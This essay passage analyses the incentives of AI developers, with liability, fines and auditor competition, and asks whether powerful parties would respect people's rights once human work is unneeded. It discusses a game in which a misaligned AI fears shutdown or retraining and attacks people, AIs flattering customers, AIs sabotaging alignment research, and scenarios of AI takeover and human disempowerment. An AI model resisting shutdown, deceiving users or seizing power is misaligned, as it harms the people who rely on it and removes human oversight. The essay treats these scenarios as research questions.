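But B can still win by breaking the law and cutting its safety level to just below 0.7. It would then have almost a 70% chance of a working AI, whereas it gets nothing if A succeeds. B will obey only if the expected penalty is more than 0.7 times the value of a working AI. If inspectors catch one cheat in five, the penalty itself has to be more than 3.5 times that value.

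The same calculation applies to any fine. It deters a firm that cares only about money if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule.

The European Union's AI Act generally caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of their yearly worldwide turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the cap is $1.5 billion. Suppose that skipping two months of tests would add $1 billion to its profits and that regulators have a 20% chance of finding out. The expected fine is 20% of $1.5 billion, or $300 million, which is less than a third of the gain. To deter this developer, regulators would need either a chance of detection above 67% or a fine above $5 billion, which is 10% of turnover.

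All of these figures except the 3% are invented, and if the gain were only $200 million, the existing fine would be enough. But 3% of turnover is about 11 days' sales for any company, and a fine of that size can't deter a shortcut that adds more than that to profits, even if the company is sure to be caught.

The EU can also order a model off its market, which a developer may fear more than the fine. If a ban would cost the developer in the example another $4 billion in profit, its expected penalty would be 0.2 × $5.5 billion, or $1.1 billion, and obeying the rule would be just worthwhile. But a lead may be worth far more than two months of sales if the company can use its new model to build the next one faster.

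### When the harm is larger than the company

Under liability law, nobody has to guess the right fine, because the company pays for the harm it causes. This fails if the company can't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible bill for $100,000 exactly like one for $30,000. If a firm has to pay for every accident it causes, it chooses the spending on care, x, that minimises

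x + p(x) × (the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident. For society, the right amount of care is the one that minimises the same sum with the full harm in it.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its model has a 3% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $2 billion would lower the chance to 2%. That prevents an expected $5 billion of damage, so it's worth doing. But the developer can't lose more than its $100 billion, so the precaution saves it only 1% of that, or $1 billion. A developer that thinks only of its own money will skip it.

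A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, works better. The developer now escapes all liability by taking the precaution, so it spends $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $3 billion (3% of its $100 billion in assets). A developer with less than about $67 billion in assets would skip the precaution under this rule too. A court must also know what reasonable care is, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. And the precaution leaves a 2% risk of a large harm, for which the careful developer would owe its victims nothing.

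Insurance could cover some of this, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys full coverage for a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Insurers can charge careful firms less if they can check firms' precautions, but without such checks an insured firm may become more careless.

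Shavell (2005) considers a minimum asset requirement, which stops people from taking up dangerous activities when they can't pay for the damage but disadvantages those with too few assets to qualify. In AI, it would probably leave fewer and richer developers. That would lower the risk in most versions of the 2013 race model, but it would also weaken the competition that makes AI cheap.

Amodei wants AI companies to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and he also wants safety regulation. thezvi, who criticises much of the rest of his plan, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

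### Car inspections

Many American states license private garages to test exhaust fumes. Drivers want their cars to pass, but other people breathe the fumes when a polluting car passes. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't attract drivers with discounts, but they can attract them by being lenient. The drivers' repair business may be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the station the next year.

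Each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a station was associated with a pass rate 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher. Only 7% of cars fail, so an extra rival lets through about one in a hundred of the cars that should fail. The first rival had about three times as large an effect. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, didn't become more lenient when they had neighbours, which makes competition the likely cause. New stations responded about four times as strongly as established ones. Three-quarters of the new stations closed within two years, so they had the least to lose, like the players who fell behind.

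*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that competition had a much larger effect in Chile. The government there decides how many exhaust-testing stations each area has, and it added competitors in 13 areas. When a competitor opened, the pass rate at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so they rejected about half as many cars. Air pollution in these areas rose by about 20%. Existing stations began to pass more cars at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently to build a reputation for being lenient.

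The effect was strongest where a station had previously had no competitors. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effects found in New York, where most stations already had competitors and many were already lenient. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many stations, they found almost no effect there either. A small effect from adding one more competitor therefore doesn't mean that competition as a whole does little harm.

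### What monitoring explains

The New York tests provide the best evidence on monitoring. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which finish only after a lot of driving. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could still pass with two unfinished checks, and newer cars with only one, so cheating was harder on the newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The stations, test prices and penalties were the same for both groups. This suggests that a test that is hard to fake can stop competition from weakening a rule.

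A stricter standard doesn't by itself ensure compliance. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Inspectors had probably adjusted the results, since so many owners were unlikely to have repaired their cars at once. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that links fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions by carmakers. Volkswagen had installed devices that changed how a car ran when they detected signs of a laboratory test.

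More policing may not be enough either. New York audited every station at least once in 2010, but it revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109, together less than 2% of stations. Barahona and colleagues consider enforcement in Chile already intensive. When most stations cheat in the same way, inspectors can't pick out the bad ones by their pass rates, and the state can't credibly threaten anything worse than closing a station. They recommend giving each area a single station, which companies would compete to run. Alternatively, the state could assign drivers to stations and charge them for switching.

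AI developers who choose and pay their own auditors are in the same position as drivers who choose their own garage. thezvi supports independent audits of developers' risk reports, but asks who the auditors will be and doubts that a law could specify the reports well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. If the lesson from Chile applies to AI, a regulator should assign auditors to developers.

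Air travel is a more encouraging example. In 1978, the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes but kept its federal safety rules much the same. The change made airlines compete harder, but flying continued to get safer, as it had for decades, largely because of better technology.

Financial pressure still affected safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that airlines, especially the smaller ones, tended to have more accidents after less profitable years. She doesn't treat this as evidence for or against deregulation, because deregulation's effect on safety would also depend on how it affected profits. Accidents were rare in any case. Between 1980 and 1986, the airlines she studied had about three per million departures, and most were not fatal.

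Rose notes that an airline's compliance depends on what the rule costs it, the chance that inspectors detect a violation, and the penalty, the same three quantities used in the EU fine calculation. Detection is likely for the worst failures, since an airline can hardly hide a crash. State monitoring is only part of the explanation, because passengers, crews and insurers all lose from a crash and so have their own reasons to avoid a dangerous airline. But a driver gains from a dishonest exhaust test. The Chilean data fit this explanation. Lenient stations also passed more cars with safety defects, but Barahona and colleagues found no sign of more road accidents. Drivers may repair bad brakes whatever the certificate says, because their own lives depend on them.

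Customers will push developers to prevent harms that affect the customers, but regulators will have to look for harms that affect other people. A bank will notice if an AI system it bought loses depositors' money, and will switch suppliers. If the same system helps a criminal attack a hospital, the bank loses nothing, and it may be difficult to prove which model the criminal used.

### Can developers compete to be trusted?

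Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on people who care about safety, above all recruits. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to hire joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few recruits do, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

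This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and, unlike most customers, can judge a developer's precautions from experience. But the only evidence is Amodei's own account. thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to get the job, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want. A company may also copy the practices recruits can see and neglect the ones they can't. Companies have paused work for safety reasons, but they have also dropped safety pledges, and Amodei himself says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

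thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which makes its rivals hurry to build superintelligence too. He also considers the safety practices at the "top" badly inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that the method works best for the leading company, works to some extent for others, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a careful team with a long lead really does make the world safer, because it can afford more precautions. But if its rivals speed up in response, the lead shrinks and the extra safety goes with it.

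Recruits' influence also depends on how much developers need them. If AI systems take over most AI research, a company will lose less when a principled researcher turns it down.

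## Why do powerful parties obey rules, and would they if human work were not needed?

Researchers can influence an AI company because it would lose something if they left. Citizens have similar influence over governments, which need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in armies. An inspector can shut a restaurant because the state will back the inspector with force, but no stronger body will force the state to obey the law. Economists call a rule self-enforcing when those able to break it keep it because they would lose more by breaking it. Rules that limit a government must be self-enforcing, and so must any rules for a company that has grown too powerful for governments to punish.

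### How citizens restrain a ruler

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that officials will respect citizens' rights only if doing so is in their own interest, which depends on whether citizens can act together. In his model, a ruler faces two groups and can stay in power with the support of either one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the groups are merchants and farmers and the ruler wants to take 3 from the merchants. Resisting costs each group 1. If both resist, the ruler falls and the merchants keep their money. If only the merchants resist, they lose 4 instead of 3. The farmers have no immediate reason to help, and the ruler can give them 1 of the 3 he takes, so resisting would cost them 2.

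The farmers may still resist if they expect to be the next victims and think the merchants will help only those who helped them. Giving up 2 now to avoid losing 3 later can be worthwhile. Once the ruler knows that both groups will resist a violation, he won't attempt one, so a country where this works well may see very little resistance. But the groups have to agree on what counts as a violation. A constitution helps by defining this publicly, so each group knows when to resist and can expect the other to do the same.

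In one of Weingast's examples, England's Tories put up with royal attacks on their rivals, the Whigs, until James II turned on the Tories as well. The two parties then joined to replace him in 1688, and Parliament wrote down what a king could not do.

This argument assumes that the ruler will fall if both groups turn against him. He will if he needs the merchants' taxes and the farmers' sons as soldiers. If AI systems could raise the revenue, run the government offices and do the fighting, the two groups might unite against him and still be unable to stop him.

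### Why promises of money were not enough

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson ask why 19th-century elites gave the vote to people who would probably use it to tax them. They argue that elites feared revolution and could not credibly promise to share their wealth. The poor could threaten revolution only occasionally, such as in a bad year when many were angry at once, and the elite would have no reason to keep paying after the danger passed.

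Suppose people value a payment next year at 90% of the same payment today. A payment of 1 every year forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. Suppose also that a revolution would be worth 5 to the poor, after subtracting the deaths and damage. A promise of 1 a year is worth twice as much as a revolution if the elite pays every year. But if the poor can threaten revolution in only one year out of five, and the elite pays only in those years, the promise is worth 1 now plus an average of 0.2 in each later year, or 2.8 after discounting. That is less than 5, so the poor would do better to revolt while they can.

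The vote makes the elite's offer credible because it lets the poor set taxes even in years when they can't threaten revolution. Oddly, people who can revolt more often may be less likely to get the vote. If the poor could threaten revolution every second year, the elite's promise would be worth 5.5, and the elite could prevent a revolution without giving up control.

An elite could also try to take the vote back in a year without unrest, so the explanation holds only if cancelling elections is harder than skipping a payment. It probably is, because a cancelled election is a clear violation that people can use as a signal to resist at the same time.

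Promises to share the gains from AI have the same weakness. A company or government that promises generous payments in twenty years makes that promise while it still needs workers, customers and voters. If it won't need these people by then, they would be wiser to ask now for votes or shares, which would give them some control later. Even votes and shares will help only if the rules that protect them survive.

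### What a powerful party stands to lose

A repeated game shows how much depends on the value of human cooperation. Suppose a strong party gains 1 a year from cooperating with everyone else under the existing rules, and again values next year at 90% of this year. Keeping the rules is worth 10. Alternatively, it can seize what the others own, once, after which they never cooperate with it again. A seizure worth less than 10 is not tempting. In general, the strong party keeps the rules if

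yearly value of cooperation ÷ (1 − discount factor) > value of the seizure,

where the discount factor is 0.9 in this example.

Now suppose AI does most of the work and human cooperation is worth only 0.1 a year. Keeping the rules is then worth 1, so a seizure worth 2 or 5 becomes attractive, even though the law and the strong party's character haven't changed.

Seizures can also fail. If an attempt has an even chance of failing and leaving the strong party with nothing, the prize has to be twice as large to be tempting as it would if success were certain. Citizens who can resist together therefore protect themselves even when their work is worth little, unless AI also makes resistance easier to defeat.

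A company or government that expects to lose its position to a rival soon also has less reason to protect its long-term relationships. If the strong party has a 20% chance each year of losing its position to a competitor, cooperation that yields 1 a year is worth only about 3.6 in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)).

But this calculation assumes that the strong party obeys the rules because it needs other people's work. It may instead obey them because it needs the property system. A rich owner, human or AI, wants to lend money, sign contracts and hold land without having to defend everything by force. If it robs people who can't work, other owners may conclude that they are next and stop trusting it. AI would then not necessarily make seizing property more attractive, because secure property would be just as valuable to the owner when human work is no longer needed.

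Suppose secure property is worth 1 a year to the strong party, or 10 in total, in addition to the 1 that it still gets from human work. How large a seizure must be to tempt it then depends on how other owners would react:

| What the strong party would lose by a seizure | Smallest tempting seizure |
|---|---|
| Human cooperation worth 1 a year | 10 |
| Human cooperation worth 0.1 a year | 1 |
| The same 0.1, and the property system for certain | 11 |
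| The same 0.1, and a one in ten chance of losing the property system | 2 |

People without work are as safe as they were before if seizing their property is certain to destroy trust among owners. But if owners think such a seizure has no bearing on their own safety, these people are nearly as exposed as if the property system didn't exist. Owners have sometimes thought this way, as the history of dispossessed peoples shows. A richer economy could make seizure more or less likely, because it raises both the value of secure property and the value of what can be seized.

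### How the economy, the state and culture could all turn away from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the best-known case that people will lose their influence. It argues that the economy, the state and culture have served human interests fairly reliably only because all three needed human participation. AI can end that need by doing the work better or more cheaply, even if it never rebels.

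Firms replace workers with AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. People then lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces. Managers also hand decisions to AI systems, at first because the systems give good advice and later because people are too slow to follow what is happening.

A state that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them. That reason becomes much weaker if the state gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits. AI can also draft, explain and carry out laws. Elected politicians would still sign those laws, but they might understand them less and less.

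Kulveit and colleagues argue that selection has limited how harmful a culture can be to its own members. Groups whose ideas made their members sick, idle or childless have tended to lose ground to other groups, so widespread ideas have had to be at least compatible with keeping people alive and productive. If AI systems produce most stories, arguments and even companionship, and the economy no longer needs productive people, ideas that are bad for people can spread without weakening the groups that hold them.

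People might withstand any one of these changes alone, because they could use one kind of power to defend another. For example, voters could tax AI companies to replace lost wages. But Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss to make the others harder to repair. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and on persuading the public that resistance is backward. A friendlier government then lets them replace people faster, which gives them more money to spend. The state can also use AI to influence what citizens believe, and citizens who can't agree on what is happening can't resist together, which Weingast's model requires them to do.

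The paper concludes that this could end in permanent loss of control and possibly extinction, because keeping billions of people alive and well takes land, energy and other resources that would then have more profitable uses. Its authors don't think anyone has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

Each link is believable on its own, and lobbying by rich industries is nothing new. But the argument gives only the direction of each effect, without estimating its strength. Whether the loss of influence levels off or keeps growing depends on those strengths, which no one has measured. If every 10 units of lost influence cause another 5, an initial loss of 10 levels off at 20 in total, but if they cause another 12, the loss keeps growing.

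### Weak people whom the law already protects

Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2025, pointed out that every individual is already extremely weak compared with everyone else combined, who could easily kill them or take everything they own. Most people don't live in fear of this, because they belong to a legal system that protects them. Retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and state benefits without working. Barnett thinks people could live the same way among AIs that are collectively much stronger than they are, by trading land, businesses and shares for what they need.

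Barnett also compares humanity's future with the decline of the British aristocracy. The industrial revolution took away much of the aristocracy's relative power, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people became better off. He adds that AIs may deserve moral consideration, in which case a world where they flourish and people matter less might be good.

Ian Turner, another member of the forum, asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep people out of their habitat. He also asked what would happen if AIs managed capital better than people do. Even a small difference in returns compounds, so AIs could eventually own nearly everything while obeying every law.

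The comparison with one weak individual is flawed because the people who protect that individual are weak individuals too, and each wants the law against murder for their own sake. If people as a group became weak, their safety would depend on parties that don't need that law to protect themselves. The aristocrats' case supports Barnett better, since the new industrialists wanted secure property as much as the old landowners did. But the aristocrats also lost much of their power over the laws, so their case is less reassuring about whether ordinary people could still change the rules.

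A more ambitious answer to Turner is to make sure AIs need the law too. Guive Assadi argues that AIs should be able to own property. AIs that owned property would want it to be secure when they dealt with one another, which would give them a reason not to undermine the property system by robbing people.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, make a related case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), using a different game. Its players are people and a powerful AI whose goals conflict with theirs. The AI has reason to fear that people will switch it off or retrain it, and people have reason to fear that it will attack. Suppose each side gets 3 from peace, while a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off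 at peace than if both attacked.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that humans and AIs could trade repeatedly. If trade is worth 1 a year to each side, or 10 in total, an attack that gains 1 but ends all future trade no longer makes sense.

This works only as long as people have something to sell. Economists often reply that they always will because of comparative advantage, since even someone who is worse at everything can do tasks that would take up a more productive person's time. Kulveit objects that an AI short of time can start another copy of itself. Its time then costs only as much as running the copy, which could leave human wages at one ten-thousandth of today's minimum wage. Dealing with slow humans might then be more trouble than their work is worth. People could still sell land or rent out capital, but an AI that can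 take them by force has less to lose from a war than one that depends on human skill.

Property rights would give AIs a reason to obey the law, but they may also speed up the process that worries Turner and could help AIs gain the power to change the law. Davidson, a researcher who replied to Kulveit, is uneasy about companies with no human owners that can own property, make profits and lobby governments. He would want a human to ultimately own such a company unless there were strong evidence that the AIs deeply share human goals.

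Trammell, the economist whose essay with Patel predicts extreme inequality, points out with Ho that rich countries already support many people who do not work. This is a serious objection to the view that states look after only those they need. But most of these people can vote, and many used to work or have relatives who do, so their treatment may still depend indirectly on human work.

### The economists' silent assumption

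Kulveit thinks much of the disagreement comes from how economists simplify. They have to leave out nearly everything to get a model they can solve, and they usually leave out how property rights survive. A property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company. It has value because the state will use force on the owner's behalf, and totalitarian and colonial governments have shown that a state can stop doing so. An economist who assumes property is secure is therefore also assuming something about who will hold power, usually without defending that assumption.

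He gives Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* as an example, and thinks there is about a one in a hundred chance that its central assumptions hold. More generally, he imagines an analysis that takes the usual view on ten questions, any of which could reverse the conclusion. If the usual view has a 60% chance of being right on each question, the chance that it is right on all ten is only 0.6% (0.6^10).

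That last calculation is too harsh because it treats the ten questions as unrelated and counts an analysis as worthless if even one answer is wrong. One economist who read Kulveit's criticism agreed with most of it and said that reviewers and journals make it very hard to publish work with unusual assumptions. Another reader asked for examples of models whose conclusions fail, and thought that predictions of very fast growth and a falling labour share would still hold even if some consumers were AIs or if AI changed what people want.

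The second reader is probably right about growth and labour's share, because machines can produce most of the output no matter who consumes it. But predictions about who gets that output depend heavily on the law. Trammell and Patel's forecast of enormous family fortunes assumes that courts will protect those fortunes for a century, and their proposed worldwide tax would work only if governments were willing and able to collect it.

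### Does the danger need misaligned AI?

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that the people it is supposed to serve don't share. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that Kulveit's scenario is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a small group of people ends up with the power that everyone else loses. He thinks all people could lose power while AI serves them faithfully, but that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

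Davidson expects people to keep their wealth. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, anyone can run more copies, which should push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything they earn above that. Human owners would also have excellent AI advisers to invest for them. Davidson expects this money to preserve people's influence over culture, because they decide what to pay for. He also doesn't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if truthful AIs were warning them about it. Cooperation would be easier because few people would have to agree and they would meet repeatedly.

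Kulveit answered that it depends on what "aligned" means. Most people would call an AI aligned if it did what its developer wants and settled conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such AIs. It couldn't happen if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, but that definition would already include the solution.

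Kulveit also expects a state's AI systems to serve the institution rather than its leaders. Much of British government happens in the name of the king, who has little say in it. The tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century, when the king could largely decide on the taxes and spend the money. If government AIs serve the institution, presidents and ministers could end up with little say, like today's king. If the AIs serve a president personally, the country becomes something close to a dictatorship, which he thinks both officials and citizens would fight.

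A reader of the exchange objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to overrule Parliament. Later kings gave way partly because they knew this. This is a good objection, and it suggests that people with formal power usually notice when they are losing it. But Parliament could resist the king because he needed its money and its members' support. A president who tries to take control back from AI systems may find that the state no longer needs the president.

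On property, Kulveit said the state would matter more once people lived on investments instead of wages. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. A co-author of Kulveit's gave what seems to be the better answer, that someone who loses their savings today can still earn a living, but a pensioner with no work to go back to may starve if they lose their pension. The co-author added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, however good their advisers. Another participant noted that laws restricting such investments would keep out AIs at least as much as people, which makes a few people more likely than AIs to end up with the wealth.

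They also disagreed about whether buyers control culture. Kulveit argued that culture largely determines what people want. Anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money already influence the opinions of some of the world's richest men. Davidson replied that people would own the AIs that produce culture. His critics answered that people already produce clickbait for money, and that companies competing for attention would tell their AIs to do the same.

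Another co-author explained how even powerful people might knowingly give up control. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI takes over. Once some leaders take that deal, others may have to follow to keep up. Leaders who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right. The same co-author expected safe AI to be much less capable or more expensive than unsafe AI. Competition could then stop companies from using aligned AI even if engineers knew how to build it, much as team A in the race model gave up precautions it could have taken.

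Davidson conceded that competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI is a real danger. He tried to build the strongest version of Kulveit's scenario and found it more convincing than he expected. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies sell fewer truthful ones and come to believe their own excuses. Countries can't reach a safe agreement because neither side's AI can check the other's without seeing all of its training data and code, which neither government will allow. Davidson still thought this scenario unlikely, partly because employees and leaders would have strong reasons to want the truth.

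He also argues that people could see a gradual loss of power and respond with the help of better AI, while a coup might be over before anyone could act. And he thinks mildly misaligned AI may not last long, because millions of AIs researching the problem for years would probably fix it, unless they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work. Both arguments are reasonable, but both depend on someone still having the power to act when the problem becomes clear. Weingast's farmers can see what is happening to the merchants, but that alone does not protect the merchants.

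*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone a faithful AI of their own would help a little, but that states and corporations also pursue goals. In its illustrative example, people now hold 60% of the world's ability to act, and states and corporations hold 20% each. States and corporations will have AIs too, probably better ones, so personal AIs alone don't guarantee that people keep their 60%.

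### Where the two sides part

Both sides expect that AI could make most human work worthless in the market, and both think misaligned AI would make the outcome much worse. They disagree about whether legal claims would keep their force once human work had lost its value. Barnett and Davidson think people who own shares or hold high office could still decide what happens, as long as courts work and AI does what its owner asks. Kulveit and his colleagues think such claims have been effective because the people who had to honour them needed something in return. Without that need, they expect the claims to remain in law but lose their force, as the king's powers have.

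The case for AI property rights also assumes that the strong will treat an attack on people's property as a threat to their own. Neither Assadi's side, which accepts this premise, nor Kulveit's, which rejects it, has proof. In the repeated game, this premise changes the smallest tempting seizure from 11 to 2.

Whether AI is misaligned matters a great deal for survival, but less for whether ordinary people keep the power to change the rules. They could lose that power even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Davidson accepts that well-aligned AI could still leave a small number of owners, executives and officials in charge, because states would have less reason to care about citizens whose work has no value. A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that society probably serves people partly because it needs their work, and expected power to become concentrated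 once it no longer does.

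## What happened to people whose work the powerful did not need?

If states look after people only because they need those people's work, people should have fared badly wherever rulers could do without them. No past group fits that description exactly, but several come close. Citizens of oil states had governments that could pay their bills without taxing them. Pensioners and many disabled people do no paid work. American settlers wanted Native American land but had little use for Native American labour. Britain's kings and landowners were still there after the economy that had made them important was gone.

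### Oil and dictators

An oil field can earn billions of dollars a year with a few thousand workers. A government that owns one can keep taxes low, reward its supporters and hire more police.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether governments that rely on oil are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP, and scored democracy from 0 to 10. After adjusting for income, religion, past government and a few other factors, he found that each extra percentage point of reliance went with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower five years later. For Nigeria and Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, that implies a score roughly 1.5 points lower than if they had exported no fuel.

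Exports of metals and other minerals were also associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other crops were not. This fits the idea that people are safer when their work is needed, since farming employs far more people than drilling. It also fits the simpler idea that what matters is how much money the state controls, because crop earnings go mostly to private growers. Ross found only partial evidence of how oil helps rulers. Adjusting for how much governments relied on personal and business taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, and adjusting for military spending reduced it by 6%.

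Countries with oil also differ from other countries in ways that are hard to measure. Saudi Arabia might well have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. Researchers can remove the influence of a country's unchanging traits by comparing the country with its own past. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their case on comparisons of this kind, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make countries less democratic. When they examined 53 resource-dependent countries individually, resource income and democracy moved in opposite directions in eight, moved in the same direction in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26.

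Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that two centuries is too long a period. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. They also objected that a country's own past is the wrong comparison when the whole world is changing. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. The gap is easy to see in the yearly chance that a country became a democracy:

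| Period and dividing line (oil income per person) | Countries below the line | Countries above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980, $100 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002, $100 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980, $500 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002, $500 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Over 22 years, a yearly chance of 3.51% adds up to about 54%, and one of 0.74% to about 15%.

Andersen and Ross think the change came from nationalisation. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on them. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If this is right, oil began to protect dictators only when the money reached them. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove it.

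Andersen and Ross's statistical case is decent but not overwhelming. They tried several years as the dividing point, and in the version that looks one year ahead, oil's overall effect is clearly negative only when the dividing year is 1982 or later. Oil also explains only about 3% of the variation in producers' democracy scores after 1984. But when Lall reran the analysis with a method that corrects for missing data, the results supported Andersen and Ross.

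Political scientists haven't fully settled how oil affects authoritarian rule. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, calls the evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer robust. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but they agree there is substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. Some political scientists still suspect that the pattern comes from events peculiar to the Middle East and North Africa. Ross's estimate fell by about 60% when he separated out the Arabian Peninsula, though it remained significant.

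### What oil did to countries with working institutions

Oil seems to affect a country much less if it is already a democracy. Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil prolongs dictatorships but has no average effect on democracies. Norway, which now saves much of its oil money in a public fund, relied on fuel exports for 13.5% of GDP in 1995, and Iran relied on them for 12% in 1983, so reliance on oil can't explain why the two countries have such different governments. Guyana, which is poorer than Norway, began pumping oil on a large scale only in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics, though it has had only a few years to do so.

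In Ross's model, oil reduces democracy less in richer countries. He imagines a country of 20 million people that finds an oil field worth $10 billion a year. The country loses 0.93 points on the democracy scale if income was $800 a person before the discovery, and 0.16 points if income was $8,000.

Institutions seem to make a similar difference to economic growth. *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, by Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, finds that natural resources lower a country's income where institutions let people get rich by seizing what others produce, and raise it where institutions reward production. Masi (2024) finds that income from concentrated resources such as oil wells and mines weakens a state's ability to collect taxes, but not where political institutions limit the executive's power. Neither result is about democracy itself, and some of the apparent benefit of good institutions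 may come from other advantages these countries have, such as an educated population.

If AI profits work like oil money, they will probably do more to keep existing dictatorships in power than to bring down established democracies. But oil frees a ruler only from needing taxpayers, while AI might also replace soldiers, police officers and clerks.

The Gulf states also complicate the idea that people do well when their work is needed. Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work and have few political rights. Citizens, whose work is needed much less, get free health care and well-paid government jobs. This outcome passes the first test of a broadly beneficial outcome for citizens, but it fails the third because they have very little power to change the rules.

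### Pensioners and disabled people

Rich democracies spend large sums on people who will never work again. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, public spending on pensions rose from about 6.6% of GDP in 2000 to about 7.7% shortly before the pandemic. Spending on sickness and disability has stayed at around 2%.

Pension spending rose because the share of the population over 65 grew from about 13% to about 17% in the same years. Dividing spending by that share shows that spending per older person fell from about 51% of GDP per person in 2000 to about 45% at the end of the period. Governments have become a little less generous to each pensioner, but they have come nowhere near abandoning them.

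State pensions and disability benefits are strong evidence against the claim that states care only for people whose work they need. They are weaker evidence about AI, because pensioners vote, and in most countries they vote more than the young. Workers also expect to grow old, so if they vote for lower pensions, they cut their own. Disability benefits have some of the same protection, since anyone can have a stroke or a car accident. AI systems and the people who own most of them don't have this personal reason to protect pensions, because the systems will never retire and the owners won't need a state pension.

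Britain offers a rough way to separate the influence of voting power from that of the need for work. From April 2015 to April 2019, the government raised the basic state pension from £115.95 a week to £129.20, or 11%. The main unemployment benefit for adults stayed at £73.10 while prices rose by about 8%. The unemployed did worse than pensioners even though they were potential workers and pensioners mostly weren't. A government that wants people to take jobs has a reason to keep their benefits low, which doesn't apply to an 80-year-old. The result fits voting power much better than the need for work, although it comes from one country over four years.

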